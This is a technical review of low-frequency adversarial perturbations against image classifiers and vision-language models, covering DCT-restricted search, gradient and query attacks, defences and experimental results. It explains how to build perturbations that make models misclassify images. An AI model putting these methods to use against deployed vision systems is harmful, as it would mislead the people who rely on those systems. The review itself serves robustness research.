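# Low-frequency adversarial perturbations: how they are found, how often they succeed and how visible they are

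## Adversarial perturbations, spatial frequency and the cosine transform

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. Researchers had shown by 2004 that spam filters are vulnerable to such changes, according to NIST (2025), the US standards institute. The topic became a large field of research after the same problem was found in neural networks that label photographs. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) added faint patterns to photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, had labelled correctly. The altered photographs looked much the same to a person, but AlexNet labelled every one shown in the paper as an ostrich.

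Most adversarial attacks produce fine, noise-like patterns scattered over the pixels. A low-frequency perturbation instead varies brightness and colour gradually across the image, a little like uneven lighting. Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, found that an attacker who searches only among such patterns needs far fewer tries, and they describe the resulting changes as imperceptible. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, found that low-frequency patterns are very effective against defended models but that people can see them. The two groups kept different ranges of frequencies and measured perturbation size differently, so their statements about visibility may both be right.

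### The attacker's problem

Write an image as a list $x$ of $m$ numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel, where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. Let $f(x)$ be the classifier's label for the image and $\delta$ the perturbation. Szegedy and colleagues posed the attack as a search for the smallest $\delta$ that produces a chosen wrong label $t$:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+\delta)=t \quad\text{and}\quad 0\le x_i+\delta_i\le 1 \ \text{ for every } i.$$

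The double bars stand for a measure of size. The last condition keeps every pixel value within the valid range, so that the result is still a valid image. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) calls this condition a box constraint and compares several ways to enforce it, the simplest being to clip any value outside the range.

A *targeted* attack tries to make the model output a chosen label. An *untargeted* attack only has to make the model wrong, so its condition is $f(x+\delta)\ne y$, where $y$ is the correct label. Targeted attacks are much harder when there are many labels. Most of the experiments use ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and Sharma and colleagues allowed targeted attacks twice as much change as untargeted ones.

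Another common version of the problem fixes the size in advance and looks for the most damaging perturbation within it. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, write the untargeted case in a form equivalent to

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label, and $\epsilon$ is the *norm bound*, the largest perturbation allowed. Minimising the perturbation's size gives a distance for each image, while fixing the size gives a success rate at that size. A success rate of 100% is not very informative if the attack could make its perturbations as large as it needed.

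Researchers also define success rate differently. Wang and colleagues measure the share of adversarial images that the target model labels incorrectly. Deng and Karam (2020), in *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks*, measure the share of images whose label changes. By their measure, an image that the model already labeled incorrectly can count as a success even if the new label is correct.

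### What the attacker can see

In a *white-box* attack, as NIST defines it, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its architecture and training data. For images, the useful part is the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel value. An attacker can use it to work out which way to change every pixel at once. A *black-box* attacker has little or no such knowledge. NIST also recognises intermediate cases, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters.

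Papers use "black-box" for two different situations. Guo and colleagues mean an attacker who can submit images to the model and see its outputs, as any customer of an online image-labelling service can. Sharma and colleagues mean an attacker who cannot query the model at all, and they point out the difference. Using *query attack* for the first situation and *transfer attack* for the second avoids the confusion.

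In a query attack, the attacker submits images to the target model and learns from its outputs. Some services return a confidence score for each label, while others return only the winning label, which gives the attacker much less information. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation without querying the target, using a *surrogate* model whose parameters are accessible, and then tries the finished image on the target. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) defines the transfer setting this way.

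In early experiments with small networks that read handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues found that some perturbations made for one model also fool another. A second network, with fewer units in each layer, misclassified 20.3% of the images altered to fool the first. In the opposite direction, the rate was only 6.6%. Random noise with a larger average size caused the second network no errors, so image degradation alone does not explain the effect.

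Transfer is still much less reliable than a direct attack. Wang and colleagues ran a basic repeated-gradient attack on ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, and succeeded on 99.6% of images. The same images fooled VGG-16, another convolutional network, 36.5% of the time and ViT, a transformer classifier, 7.5% of the time.

### Measuring the size of a change

Nearly all of the literature measures perturbations with one of these quantities:

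$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\delta_i^2},\qquad \mathrm{MSE}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_i\delta_i^2=\frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{m}.$$

The *maximum norm* $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value. The *Euclidean norm* $\|\delta\|_2$ is the straight-line distance between the two images, treated as points in $m$-dimensional space. It grows with the number of pixels, so it is hard to interpret without the image size. The *mean squared error* (MSE) removes this dependence by averaging the squared changes over all $m$ values. Its square root, the root-mean-square change, has the same units as brightness. A colour image of $d$ by $d$ pixels has $m=3d^2$ values, so its root-mean-square change is $\|\delta\|_2/(\sqrt{3}\,d)$.

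Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and multiplying a change on a 0-to-1 scale by 255 converts it to these grey levels. A mean squared error of 0.001 has a square root of about 0.032, so a typical value has moved by about 8 levels. The AlexNet perturbations of Szegedy and colleagues had an average root-mean-square size of 0.0065, or about 1.7 levels.

The table converts some common sizes for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values.

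| Change | Root-mean-square, in grey levels | Mean squared error | Euclidean norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square of 0.0065 | 1.7 | 0.00004 | 2.5 |
| Mean squared error of 0.001 | 8.1 | 0.001 | 12.3 |
| Every value moves by 10 levels | 10 | 0.0015 | 15.2 |
| Every value moves by 16 levels | 16 | 0.0039 | 24.3 |
| Every value moves by 32 levels | 32 | 0.0157 | 48.7 |

Wang and colleagues describe a maximum-norm bound of 16/255 as common practice, which allows perturbations up to the row for 16 levels. Deng and Karam used a bound of 10 levels for their conventional baseline attack, and Sharma and colleagues set a bound of 32 levels for targeted attacks.

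The maximum norm and the Euclidean norm can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. If a single colour value in the image changes from 0 to 1, both norms are 1, which is the largest possible maximum norm. If every value changes by one grey level instead, the maximum norm is only 1/255, but the Euclidean norm is about 1.5.

None of the measures depends on where the changes are. A perturbation that brightens the left half of an image by 8 levels and darkens the right half by 8 has the same maximum norm, Euclidean norm and mean squared error as one that arranges the same changes in a checkerboard of one-pixel squares. The two patterns look nothing alike because they differ in spatial frequency.

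### Spatial frequency

Spatial frequency is how quickly brightness or colour varies across an image. One cycle is a change from light to dark and back. An image that fades from dark at the left edge to light at the right completes half a cycle. A one-pixel checkerboard completes 112 cycles along each row of a 224-pixel image, and no pattern on that grid can vary faster. Photographs mix many frequencies, from low ones in broad areas of sky or wall to high ones in hair or gravel.

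Cycles per image is a natural unit for describing a classifier's input, because the pixels are the same however the image is displayed. For a person, spatial frequency is better measured in cycles per degree of visual angle, because the eye's sensitivity depends on the size of the pattern on the retina. Deng and Karam assumed a screen 60 cm away on which each pixel covers 0.0303 degrees. A 224-pixel image then spans about 6.8 degrees, so 112 cycles per image is roughly 16.5 cycles per degree. The number of cycles per degree increases with viewing distance.

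### The discrete cosine transform

To confine a perturbation to low frequencies, an attacker needs a way to take an image apart by frequency and put it back together. The usual tool is the *discrete cosine transform* (DCT), which writes an image as a weighted sum of cosine waves. For one colour channel $X$ of $d$ by $d$ pixels, the weights are

$$V_{j,k}=\sum_{a,b}X_{a,b}\,w_j(a)\,w_k(b),\qquad w_j(a)=N_j\cos\frac{\pi j(2a+1)}{2d},$$

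with $N_0=\sqrt{1/d}$ and $N_j=\sqrt{2/d}$ for every other $j$. Here $a$ is a pixel's row and $b$ its column, and all four indices run from 0 to $d-1$. The inverse transform adds the waves up again:

$$X_{a,b}=\sum_{j,k}V_{j,k}\,w_j(a)\,w_k(b).$$

The index $j$ counts the half-cycles a wave completes down the image, and $k$ counts those across it. Low frequencies are therefore in the top-left corner of $V$ and high frequencies in the bottom right. The weight $V_{0,0}$ is for a flat wave and gives the average brightness. For a colour image, the attacker transforms each channel separately. Strang (1999) explains in *The Discrete Cosine Transform* that in practice the transform is computed along every row and then down every column.

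The transform preserves the Euclidean norm, $\|V\|_2=\|X\|_2$, because it describes the same point using a new set of perpendicular axes, and this change of axes does not alter distances. The axes are the cosine waves, which the factors $N_j$ scale to length 1. Any two different waves are perpendicular, meaning that their pixel-by-pixel products sum to zero. MIT's *Discrete Cosine Transform* (2025), a set of lecture notes, proves this by turning each product of cosines into a sum of two cosines, each of which sums to zero over the row. Strang prefers to show that the waves are eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix, which guarantees that they are perpendicular.

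A row of four pixels is enough to see it work. Take the perturbation $(8,\,2,\,4,\,-6)$, in grey levels. With $d=4$ there are four waves:

| $j$ | Shape of the wave | Weight | Contribution to the four pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | flat | 4.00 | 2.00, 2.00, 2.00, 2.00 |
| 1 | half a cycle | 8.60 | 5.62, 2.33, −2.33, −5.62 |
| 2 | one cycle | −2.00 | −1.00, 1.00, 1.00, −1.00 |
| 3 | one and a half cycles | 5.09 | 1.38, −3.33, 3.33, −1.38 |

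The weight for $j=0$, for example, is $\tfrac12(8+2+4-6)=4$. Each column of contributions adds up to the original pixel. The squares of the pixels add up to $64+4+16+36=120$, and the squares of the weights add up to the same total, apart from rounding.

Keeping the waves $j=0$ and $j=1$ and setting the other two weights to zero changes the row to $(7.62,\,4.33,\,-0.33,\,-3.62)$, a smooth downward slope in place of the original zigzag. The new row retains three quarters of the original's squared size. This operation is called a low-pass filter.

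Low-pass filtering can never increase the Euclidean norm, since it only deletes weights, but it can increase the maximum norm. Applying the same filter to $(8,\,8,\,8,\,-8)$ gives $(10.83,\,6.83,\,1.17,\,-2.83)$, whose largest entry exceeds the original bound of 8. An attacker who must respect that bound can scale the whole pattern down, which keeps it purely low-frequency but weakens it. Clipping the first pixel back to 8 preserves more of the pattern but reintroduces small amounts of the deleted waves. A low-frequency perturbation that has been clipped, either to a norm bound or to the valid pixel range, is therefore only approximately low-frequency.

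### The low-frequency subspace

In two dimensions, Guo and colleagues keep the top-left $rd$ by $rd$ block of weights in $V$, set all the others to zero and apply the inverse transform. The *frequency ratio* $r$, a number between 0 and 1, determines the size of the block. The *low-frequency subspace* is the set of all perturbations this procedure can produce. They filter only the perturbation, so the photograph keeps all its fine detail.

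For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the full space has $3\times224\times224=150{,}528$ dimensions. At $r=1/8$ the attacker keeps 28 by 28 weights in each channel, which leaves $3\times28\times28=2{,}352$ dimensions, or 1/64 of the full space's.

| $r$ | Weights kept per channel | Dimensions | Fastest wave along one axis, in cycles per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 111.5 |
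| 1/4 | 56 × 56 | 9,408 | 27.5 |
| 1/8 | 28 × 28 | 2,352 | 13.5 |
| 1/16 | 14 × 14 | 588 | 6.5 |
| 1/32 | 7 × 7 | 147 | 3 |

The number of dimensions matters most to query attacks, because many of them need a number of queries roughly proportional to it. Independent random pixel noise has only a small component in this subspace, because it spreads its squared size evenly over all the waves. At $r=1/8$, noise with a root-mean-square size of 8 levels has a component of only about 1 level in the subspace.

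The cutoff for "low" frequencies varies between experiments. Sharma and colleagues ran many of their main comparisons with 128 by 128 weights on images of 299 by 299 pixels, a ratio of about 0.43, which allows waves of more than 60 cycles per image. Under Deng and Karam's viewing assumptions, the highest-frequency horizontal wave in that setting has about 7 cycles per degree, compared with about 2 at $r=1/8$ on a 224-pixel image.

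### Fourier transforms and JPEG blocks

Some attacks use the discrete Fourier transform instead. Its waves complete a whole number of cycles across the image, and for each frequency it gives an amplitude and a phase, meaning the position of the wave's peaks. The two transforms differ mainly in how they treat the image's edges. The Fourier transform treats the image as one tile in a repeating pattern. If the image fades from dark to light, the light edge of one tile meets the dark edge of the next, and representing that jump requires high frequencies. The cosine transform treats the image as mirrored at each edge, so the brightness doesn't jump there. In MIT's plots of both transforms of such a fade, the cosine weights shrink much faster as frequency rises.

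The Fourier transform has the advantage that sliding a wave sideways by a few pixels, with wrap-around at the edge, does not change its Fourier amplitude. In the cosine transform, the same slide can spread a single wave over several weights. The same cut-off therefore selects a slightly different set of perturbations in each transform.

JPEG, the image-compression format, is a larger source of confusion because it also uses the DCT but applies it to small blocks. Under the standard published by CCITT (1992), an international telecommunications committee, an encoder cuts the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and computes 64 weights for each. It then rounds each weight to a multiple of a step size from a table, and most end up as zero. Some attacks also use the block transform. Deng and Karam, for example, divide a 224-by-224 image into 784 blocks with 64 frequency bands each.

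Block frequencies and whole-image frequencies are on different scales. Within a block, the slowest non-flat wave completes half a cycle in 8 pixels. At that rate, it would complete 14 cycles across a 224-pixel image, just above the 13.5-cycle limit of the whole-image subspace at $r=1/8$. The "low" range of Deng and Karam includes waves of up to one and a half cycles per block, equivalent to 42 cycles per image. Keeping only the flat weight of every block gives 28 by 28 numbers per channel, the same number as the subspace at $r=1/8$, but it produces a mosaic of flat tiles whose hard edges contain high frequencies.

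### Adversarial training and preprocessing

A *defended model* is one that somebody has tried to protect, usually in one of two ways. *Adversarial training* means training the model on adversarial examples together with their correct labels. RBC Borealis, the laboratory that produced the study by Sharma and colleagues, writes it as

$$\min_{\phi}\ \frac{1}{I}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f(x_i+\delta_i;\,\phi),\,y_i\big),$$

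where $\phi$ stands for the model's parameters and $I$ for the number of training images. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem again, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) notes that the idea was at first impractical, because solving the inner problem took so much computation. It remains expensive, and NIST adds that it usually costs some accuracy on unaltered images. Its protection also depends on which perturbations the inner search finds during training. If that search returns almost nothing but high-frequency patterns, the model gets little practice with low-frequency ones, and Sharma and colleagues set out to test whether this leaves a gap.

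A *preprocessing defence* leaves the classifier unchanged and alters each image before classification to try to destroy any perturbation. Examples include JPEG compression and rounding the pixel values more coarsely. Sharma and colleagues tested their attacks on the leading entries in a 2017 defence competition, which included a trained noise remover, random resizing and padding, a set of shifts and rotations, and a filter that replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. Each of these ran in front of an adversarially trained model. Several preprocessing defences work much like low-pass filters, so Guo and colleagues reasoned that a perturbation with no high frequencies would pass through them largely intact.

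Defences against adversarial attacks have a poor record. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) describes a recurring cycle in which researchers propose a defence and stronger attacks later get past it. In one study that NIST cites, researchers defeated 13 published defences with attacks designed for each one.

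## Whether low-frequency changes alone can fool an image classifier

Low-frequency attacks can work only if image classifiers have exploitable weaknesses at low frequencies. Ordinary attacks give little sign of such weaknesses because, according to Guo and colleagues, searches over the full space of perturbations end almost exclusively in high-frequency solutions.

Ordinary attacks could return mostly high-frequency perturbations even if low-frequency ones worked nearly as well. At $r=1/8$, 63 of every 64 dimensions in the search space lie outside the low-frequency subspace. Many attacks also move every pixel by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, note that taking signs shifts some low-frequency information into high frequencies. The perturbations an ordinary attack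 returns are therefore poor evidence about whether low-frequency ones would work. A direct test has to confine the perturbation to low frequencies and check whether the model still fails.

Researchers ran most of these tests between 2018 and 2024, on convolutional networks such as ResNet-50. These results are now dated, but much of the evidence for low-frequency attacks still comes from them. Tests on vision-language models, which answer questions about images, followed in 2025 and 2026.

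### Random noise of equal size

In their simplest test, Guo and colleagues added random noise, rather than an attack, to 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs and counted how often ResNet-50 then got the label wrong. To make the noise, they picked a random point on a sphere of radius $\rho$ in the low-frequency subspace and applied the inverse cosine transform. Every pattern with the same $\rho$ therefore had the same Euclidean norm, whatever its frequencies. At $r=1$ the procedure produces ordinary random pixel noise.

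Larger noise caused more errors at every frequency ratio. For a given size, noise near $r=1/8$ caused the most errors and ordinary pixel noise caused the fewest. The same ratio also caused the most errors in total across all sizes up to $\rho=20$, which for a 224-pixel image is a root-mean-square change of about 13 grey levels.

Because the noise was random, its success rate estimates how common adversarial directions are in the subspace. Pixel noise also contains low-frequency waves, but at $r=1/8$ they have only an eighth of its amplitude. ResNet-50 made more mistakes when the noise was confined to the subspace, so it was more sensitive to a typical low-frequency wave than to a typical wave of any frequency.

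Guo and colleagues had predicted this result. Most of a photograph's recognisable content is at low frequencies, so they thought it plausible that training makes a network especially responsive to low-frequency patterns. The experiment supports the prediction but doesn't test that explanation.

### An attack with full gradients

Random noise is a weak attack. For a stronger test, Guo and colleagues used the Carlini–Wagner attack, a white-box method from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that looks for the smallest perturbation that works. It uses gradient descent to minimise

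$$\max\Big(Z_y(x+\delta)-\max_{k\neq y}Z_k(x+\delta)+\kappa,\;0\Big)+\lambda\,D(\delta).$$

Here $Z_k$ is the network's raw score for label $k$, and $y$ is the correct label. The first term falls to zero once some wrong label's score exceeds the correct label's by at least $\kappa$. The second term penalises the perturbation's size $D(\delta)$, measured for example by mean squared error, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

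The attacker restricts the perturbation to low frequencies by optimising the retained cosine weights instead of the pixels. This takes very little extra computation because the inverse cosine transform is linear and preserves lengths. The attacker computes the usual pixel gradient, applies the cosine transform to it and keeps only the low-frequency weights.

| $r$ | Dimensions | Success rate | Mean squared error | Root-mean-square, in grey levels |
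|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unrestricted) | 150,528 | 100% | 0.0000278 | 1.3 |
| 1/8 | 2,352 | 100% | 0.0000694 | 2.1 |
| 1/16 | 588 | 95.5% | 0.000161 | 3.2 |
| 1/32 | 147 | 56.0% | 0.000156 | 3.2 |

Low-frequency changes alone fooled the classifier on every image at $r=1/8$. Even at $r=1/32$, where no wave completes more than three cycles along either axis, the attack succeeded on more than half of the images. The average error was slightly lower there than at $r=1/16$, perhaps because the attack succeeded only on the easier images.

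The smallest low-frequency perturbation that fools a classifier can never be smaller than the smallest one overall, because the low-frequency subspace is part of the full space. At $r=1/8$, the mean squared error was 2.5 times as large as without the restriction, and the root-mean-square change about 1.6 times. An attacker who has full gradients and only wants the smallest possible norm therefore has no reason to restrict the search. The restriction may help in other situations, such as attacks with a limited number of queries or, as Sharma and colleagues found, attacks on defended models.

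Still, the perturbation grows little for a restriction that removes 63 of every 64 dimensions, as a linear approximation shows. Suppose the correct label leads by a margin $M$ that changes linearly with the pixels, with gradient $g$. The smallest perturbation that removes the lead has norm $M/\|g\|_2$, or $M/\|g_{\text{low}}\|_2$ if it must stay inside the subspace, where $g_{\text{low}}$ is the low-frequency part of the gradient. If the gradient's squared norm were spread evenly over all the waves, $\|g_{\text{low}}\|_2$ would be an eighth of $\|g\|_2$, and the restriction would raise the mean squared error by a factor of 64.

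It rose by a factor of only 2.5. On this approximation, roughly 40% of the gradient's squared size was in the lowest-frequency 1/64 of the waves. The figure is very rough, because real networks are not linear and the published errors are averages over many images, but it is far above the 1.6% that an even spread would give.

### Fourier heat maps

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, measured sensitivity one wave at a time. They added a single Fourier wave to an image,

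$$\tilde X = X + s\,v\,U_{i,j},$$

where $U_{i,j}$ is a wave scaled to norm 1, $v$ is the size of the change and $s$ is a random choice of $+1$ or $-1$. The indices $i$ and $j$ determine the wave's frequency and direction. After repeating this for many images, they plotted the model's error rate as a coloured dot at position $(i,j)$. The full set of dots is a *Fourier heat map*, with the lowest frequencies at the centre and the highest towards the edges.

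Their main maps used CIFAR-10, a ten-class collection of photographs of only 32 by 32 pixels. The waves had norm 4, a root-mean-square change of at least 18 grey levels. A network with ordinary training made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training greatly reduced errors at high frequencies but somewhat increased them at the very lowest. Training on images with added random noise had much the same effect.

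Yin and colleagues saw the loss at the lowest frequencies more clearly in a second test, in which they added filtered noise of norm 8 to the same kind of images. When the noise contained only waves of at most one cycle per image along each axis, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of either other network.

Fog is a natural low-frequency change. The ordinary network labelled 90% of artificially fogged images correctly, and the adversarially trained one labelled 73% correctly. About half of that gap is probably unrelated to fog, because adversarial training also lowered accuracy on clean images from 96% to 87%.

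For ImageNet, Yin and colleagues mapped only waves of up to 31 cycles per image along each axis. An ordinary ResNet-50 was again highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Some single waves of norm 15.7 cut its accuracy below 30%, and some of norm 24 cut it below 10%. These changes are large, but they required no gradients or search. The map also fits Guo and colleagues' noise experiment. The subspace at $r=1/8$ extends to 13.5 cycles per image, well into the sensitive range, while much smaller subspaces contain mostly the low-frequency waves that have little effect on the network.

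The heat maps show how a model responds to waves chosen by the researchers. To see which frequencies an attack uses, Yin and colleagues computed the spectra of perturbations from projected gradient descent (PGD). This standard white-box attack repeatedly takes a gradient step and then brings the perturbation back inside the norm bound. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the perturbations were spread about evenly over all frequencies, so a larger share of them was high-frequency than in photographs, whose content is concentrated at low frequencies. On the adversarially trained network, the perturbations shifted towards low frequencies.

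Yin and colleagues concluded that removing high frequencies, as JPEG compression does, should not be expected to protect a model. The ordinary network was not robust at any frequency, except perhaps the very lowest, so an attacker could easily find errors by searching the low frequencies.

In another experiment, they trained and tested ImageNet models on heavily filtered images. Accuracy was above 30% with only the low frequencies, which left simple globs of colour, and above 50% with only high frequencies that are nearly invisible to people. This suggests that both bands are vulnerable to attack because each contains information that a classifier can learn to use.

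### The weakest band depends on the training images

Maiya and colleagues argue that much of the confusion about frequencies came from relying on CIFAR-10. They attacked ResNet-18 and measured which frequencies in the perturbation most influenced its output. On CIFAR-10, high frequencies had the most influence, and adversarial training shifted that influence towards low frequencies. On ImageNet and its smaller version, TinyImageNet, low-to-middle frequencies had the most influence even before adversarial training.

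They then restricted PGD to one frequency at a time, with a maximum-norm bound of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet and TinyImageNet. On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks worked best against the ordinary model and low-frequency attacks against the adversarially trained one. ImageNet and TinyImageNet showed no such reversal, and adversarial training improved robustness across the spectrum. A different network, VGG-16, produced the same pattern of influential frequencies. They also shrank the larger images before training and concluded that image size did not explain the difference between datasets.

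The same contrast appeared after frequencies were removed from the training images. Removing 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 10 on TinyImageNet and 35 on ImageNet.

"Low" covers different ranges in these experiments. Maiya and colleagues number the frequencies from 0 to 63 and call about half of them low, whereas Guo and colleagues keep only 1/64 of the weights at $r=1/8$. The sign step also adds some high frequencies to their maximum-norm perturbations. So the results explain why low-frequency attacks look better on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, but don't confirm any particular cut-off.

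Later work broadly agrees about the datasets. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that CIFAR-10 models are sensitive to both low and high frequencies, while Tiny ImageNet models are much more vulnerable to low frequencies than to high ones. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) found that the frequencies a model is sensitive to depend on its architecture and training method as well as its dataset.

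Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness*, showed how much the dataset matters for defence. They compared CIFAR-10 with SVHN, a set of house-number photographs of the same size. Their heat maps showed that an ordinary SVHN model was sensitive to low frequencies but not to high ones, while a CIFAR-10 model was sensitive to both. They then trained models with an extra penalty,

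$$\mathcal{L}\big(f(x),y\big)+\lambda_1\,\big\|Z(x)-Z(x^{\text{low}})\big\|_2^2,$$

where $x^{\text{low}}$ is the image after low-pass filtering and $Z$ is the list of raw scores. The penalty pushes the model to give the same scores with and without the fine detail.

Against PGD with a maximum-norm bound of 0.03, the best SVHN model kept 41% accuracy, but no model trained with this penalty on CIFAR-10 or a ten-class subset of ImageNet kept any. Adding a matching penalty for high-pass-filtered images raised the best result to 12% on CIFAR-10 and 36% on the ImageNet subset. Making a model rely on low frequencies therefore helps mainly when the useful information is already concentrated there rather than spread over the whole spectrum.

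One transfer experiment by Bernhard and colleagues qualifies the case for low-frequency weaknesses. They trained some models only on low-pass-filtered images, then tested perturbations made on those models against an ordinary model. The stronger the filtering, the less often the perturbations worked. They take this to mean that the features an ordinary model shares with a low-frequency one are mostly robust. However, a failed transfer shows only that the two models have different weaknesses. The white-box results at $r=1/8$ show that an attacker with the ordinary model's own gradients can find low-frequency perturbations that work.

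Training can make a network more robust to low-frequency changes, but not necessarily to all of them. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same spectrum as fog, and its accuracy on the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%. They suggest that a model can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because so much of a photograph's content is at low frequencies. Maiya and colleagues found instead that models trained on low-frequency adversarial perturbations resist them well. The two results are compatible, because the network trained on fog-like noise did become more robust to single low-frequency waves and failed only on fog, which is not random noise.

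### A claim about bands in between

By 2024, some researchers had stopped dividing frequencies into just low and high. In *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) used wavelet packets, which split an image into a low and a high band and then repeatedly split each band the same way. Three rounds give eight bands. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues then computed the cosine similarity between the original image and its adversarial version within each band, where 1 means the contents are identical up to scale.

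The average similarity was 0.9996 in the lowest-frequency band and 0.65 in the least similar band. From this they concluded that adversarial perturbations lie mainly in the high-frequency components of low-frequency bands, but in their conclusion section they wrote the reverse, the lower-frequency components of high-frequency bands.

The similarity measure is not well suited to locating a perturbation, because it depends on how much image content a band already has. If the change in a band is unrelated to the content there, a similarity of $c$ means that the change is $\sqrt{1/c^2-1}$ times as large as the content. This ratio is about 0.03 for the lowest band and 1.2 for the other. The two changes would be equally large if the lowest band of a photograph had about 40 times as much content as the other band, which is plausible because the lowest band includes the average brightness.

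Zhang and colleagues built a query attack that changes chosen wavelet bands and ran it on a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. Changing only the lowest band fooled the classifier on 95.5% of images, more than changing any other single band they tried. Adding two more bands raised success to 99.5%, but the average attack then needed more queries (235 instead of 182) and a larger change to the image (a Euclidean norm of 2.35 instead of 1.79). Some of that increase may come from harder images on which only the combined attack succeeded.

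### Vision-language models

Most systems that people now use to interpret images are not classifiers with a fixed list of labels. In a vision-language model, an image encoder passes its output to a language model, which answers in text. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, February 2026) tested a small open vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-2B, for frequency-specific weaknesses, using 400 of SEED-Bench's multiple-choice questions about images.

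They ran PGD with a maximum-norm bound of 8/255, projecting the perturbation into the chosen band at each step.

| Attack | Success rate | Share of answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All frequencies | 81.25% | 95.25% |
| Low frequencies only | 79.00% | 95.50% |
| High frequencies only | 82.25% | 94.75% |

The low-frequency attack was about as effective as the others. It differed from the high-frequency attack by 13 questions out of 400, too few to rank the two. The first premise therefore holds for at least one recent model of this type. However, the appendix on the attack doesn't specify where the low band ends, so the result can't be matched to a value of $r$. A bound of 8/255 is also large for a white-box attack. Because every version changes about 95% of the answers at that bound, the test could easily miss a difference between bands that would matter at smaller sizes.

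Wani and colleagues also tried random noise, with amplitudes from 1/255 to 16/255. Low-frequency, high-frequency and full-spectrum noise all changed about half of the model's answers. That rate is surprisingly high, given that shifting the image slightly changed only about 6% of them. Their formula filters the noise without restoring its original norm. If they did not rescale it separately, the low-frequency noise may have been smaller than the full-spectrum noise but equally disruptive.

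In a third test, they removed frequencies instead of adding them. Removing either the fine detail or the coarse structure eventually changed the model's answer, and its confidence usually fell well before that. They infer that the model relies on low and high frequencies together rather than on any single band.

Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested eight open models with a method adapted from human vision research. They showed the models patches of faint noise, each limited to a narrow frequency band, and asked whether there was a pattern in the image. A model's threshold for a band was the contrast at which its answer was yes half the time. Sensitivity is one divided by the threshold, and plotting it against frequency gives a contrast sensitivity function like the one researchers measure in people.

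No model matched the human sensitivity curve in both shape and scale, and correlations with it ranged from 0.31 to 0.86. Most of the mismatch was at low frequencies, where the models tended to be less sensitive than people, though some were more sensitive at high frequencies. The measurements are fragile because for some models a small change in the wording of the question changed the answers considerably.

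Hernández-Cámara and colleagues then checked whether the curves predict mistakes. They added noise of equal root-mean-square size from different frequency bands to photographs and tested how well two InternVL3 models classified them. Each model's accuracy fell most when the noise was in the band where its sensitivity peaked. The researchers call this noise adversarial, but it is random, so the test is closer to the noise experiment of Guo and colleagues than to an attack. They chose these two models partly because both had a sensitivity peak at intermediate frequencies.

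This appears to conflict with the nearly equal success rates on Qwen3-VL-2B, but both the models and the strength of the tests differ. Random noise of a fixed size can show which band is somewhat more sensitive, while a strong gradient attack can succeed in every band, including the less sensitive ones.

### Relying on a band and being robust in it

In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested whether relying on the wrong frequencies makes convolutional networks easy to fool. They started with networks from an earlier project that had become more robust through training to imitate activity in the human visual cortex. They estimated which frequencies each network relied on by running PGD against it and measuring how the perturbations' power was distributed across frequencies.

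Across these networks and their controls, robustness rose with the share of power below 3.5 cycles per image (a rank correlation of 0.87). It correlated even more strongly with the share between 28 and 56 cycles (0.98), a range that earlier work had identified as critical for human object recognition. It fell as the share between 56 and 112 cycles grew. On these figures alone, relying on the frequencies people use would seem to make a network robust.

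To test whether relying on particular frequency bands affects robustness, Shao and colleagues trained new networks to favour different bands. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they scrambled the positions of all waves outside the chosen band, so that only that band was informative. This shifted the networks' reliance as intended. Networks trained to favour the 28-to-56-cycle range, either alone or together with the lowest frequencies, were less robust than ordinary networks. Favouring low frequencies alone improved robustness slightly at best, although it shifted the networks' reliance far more than training them to imitate the brain had.

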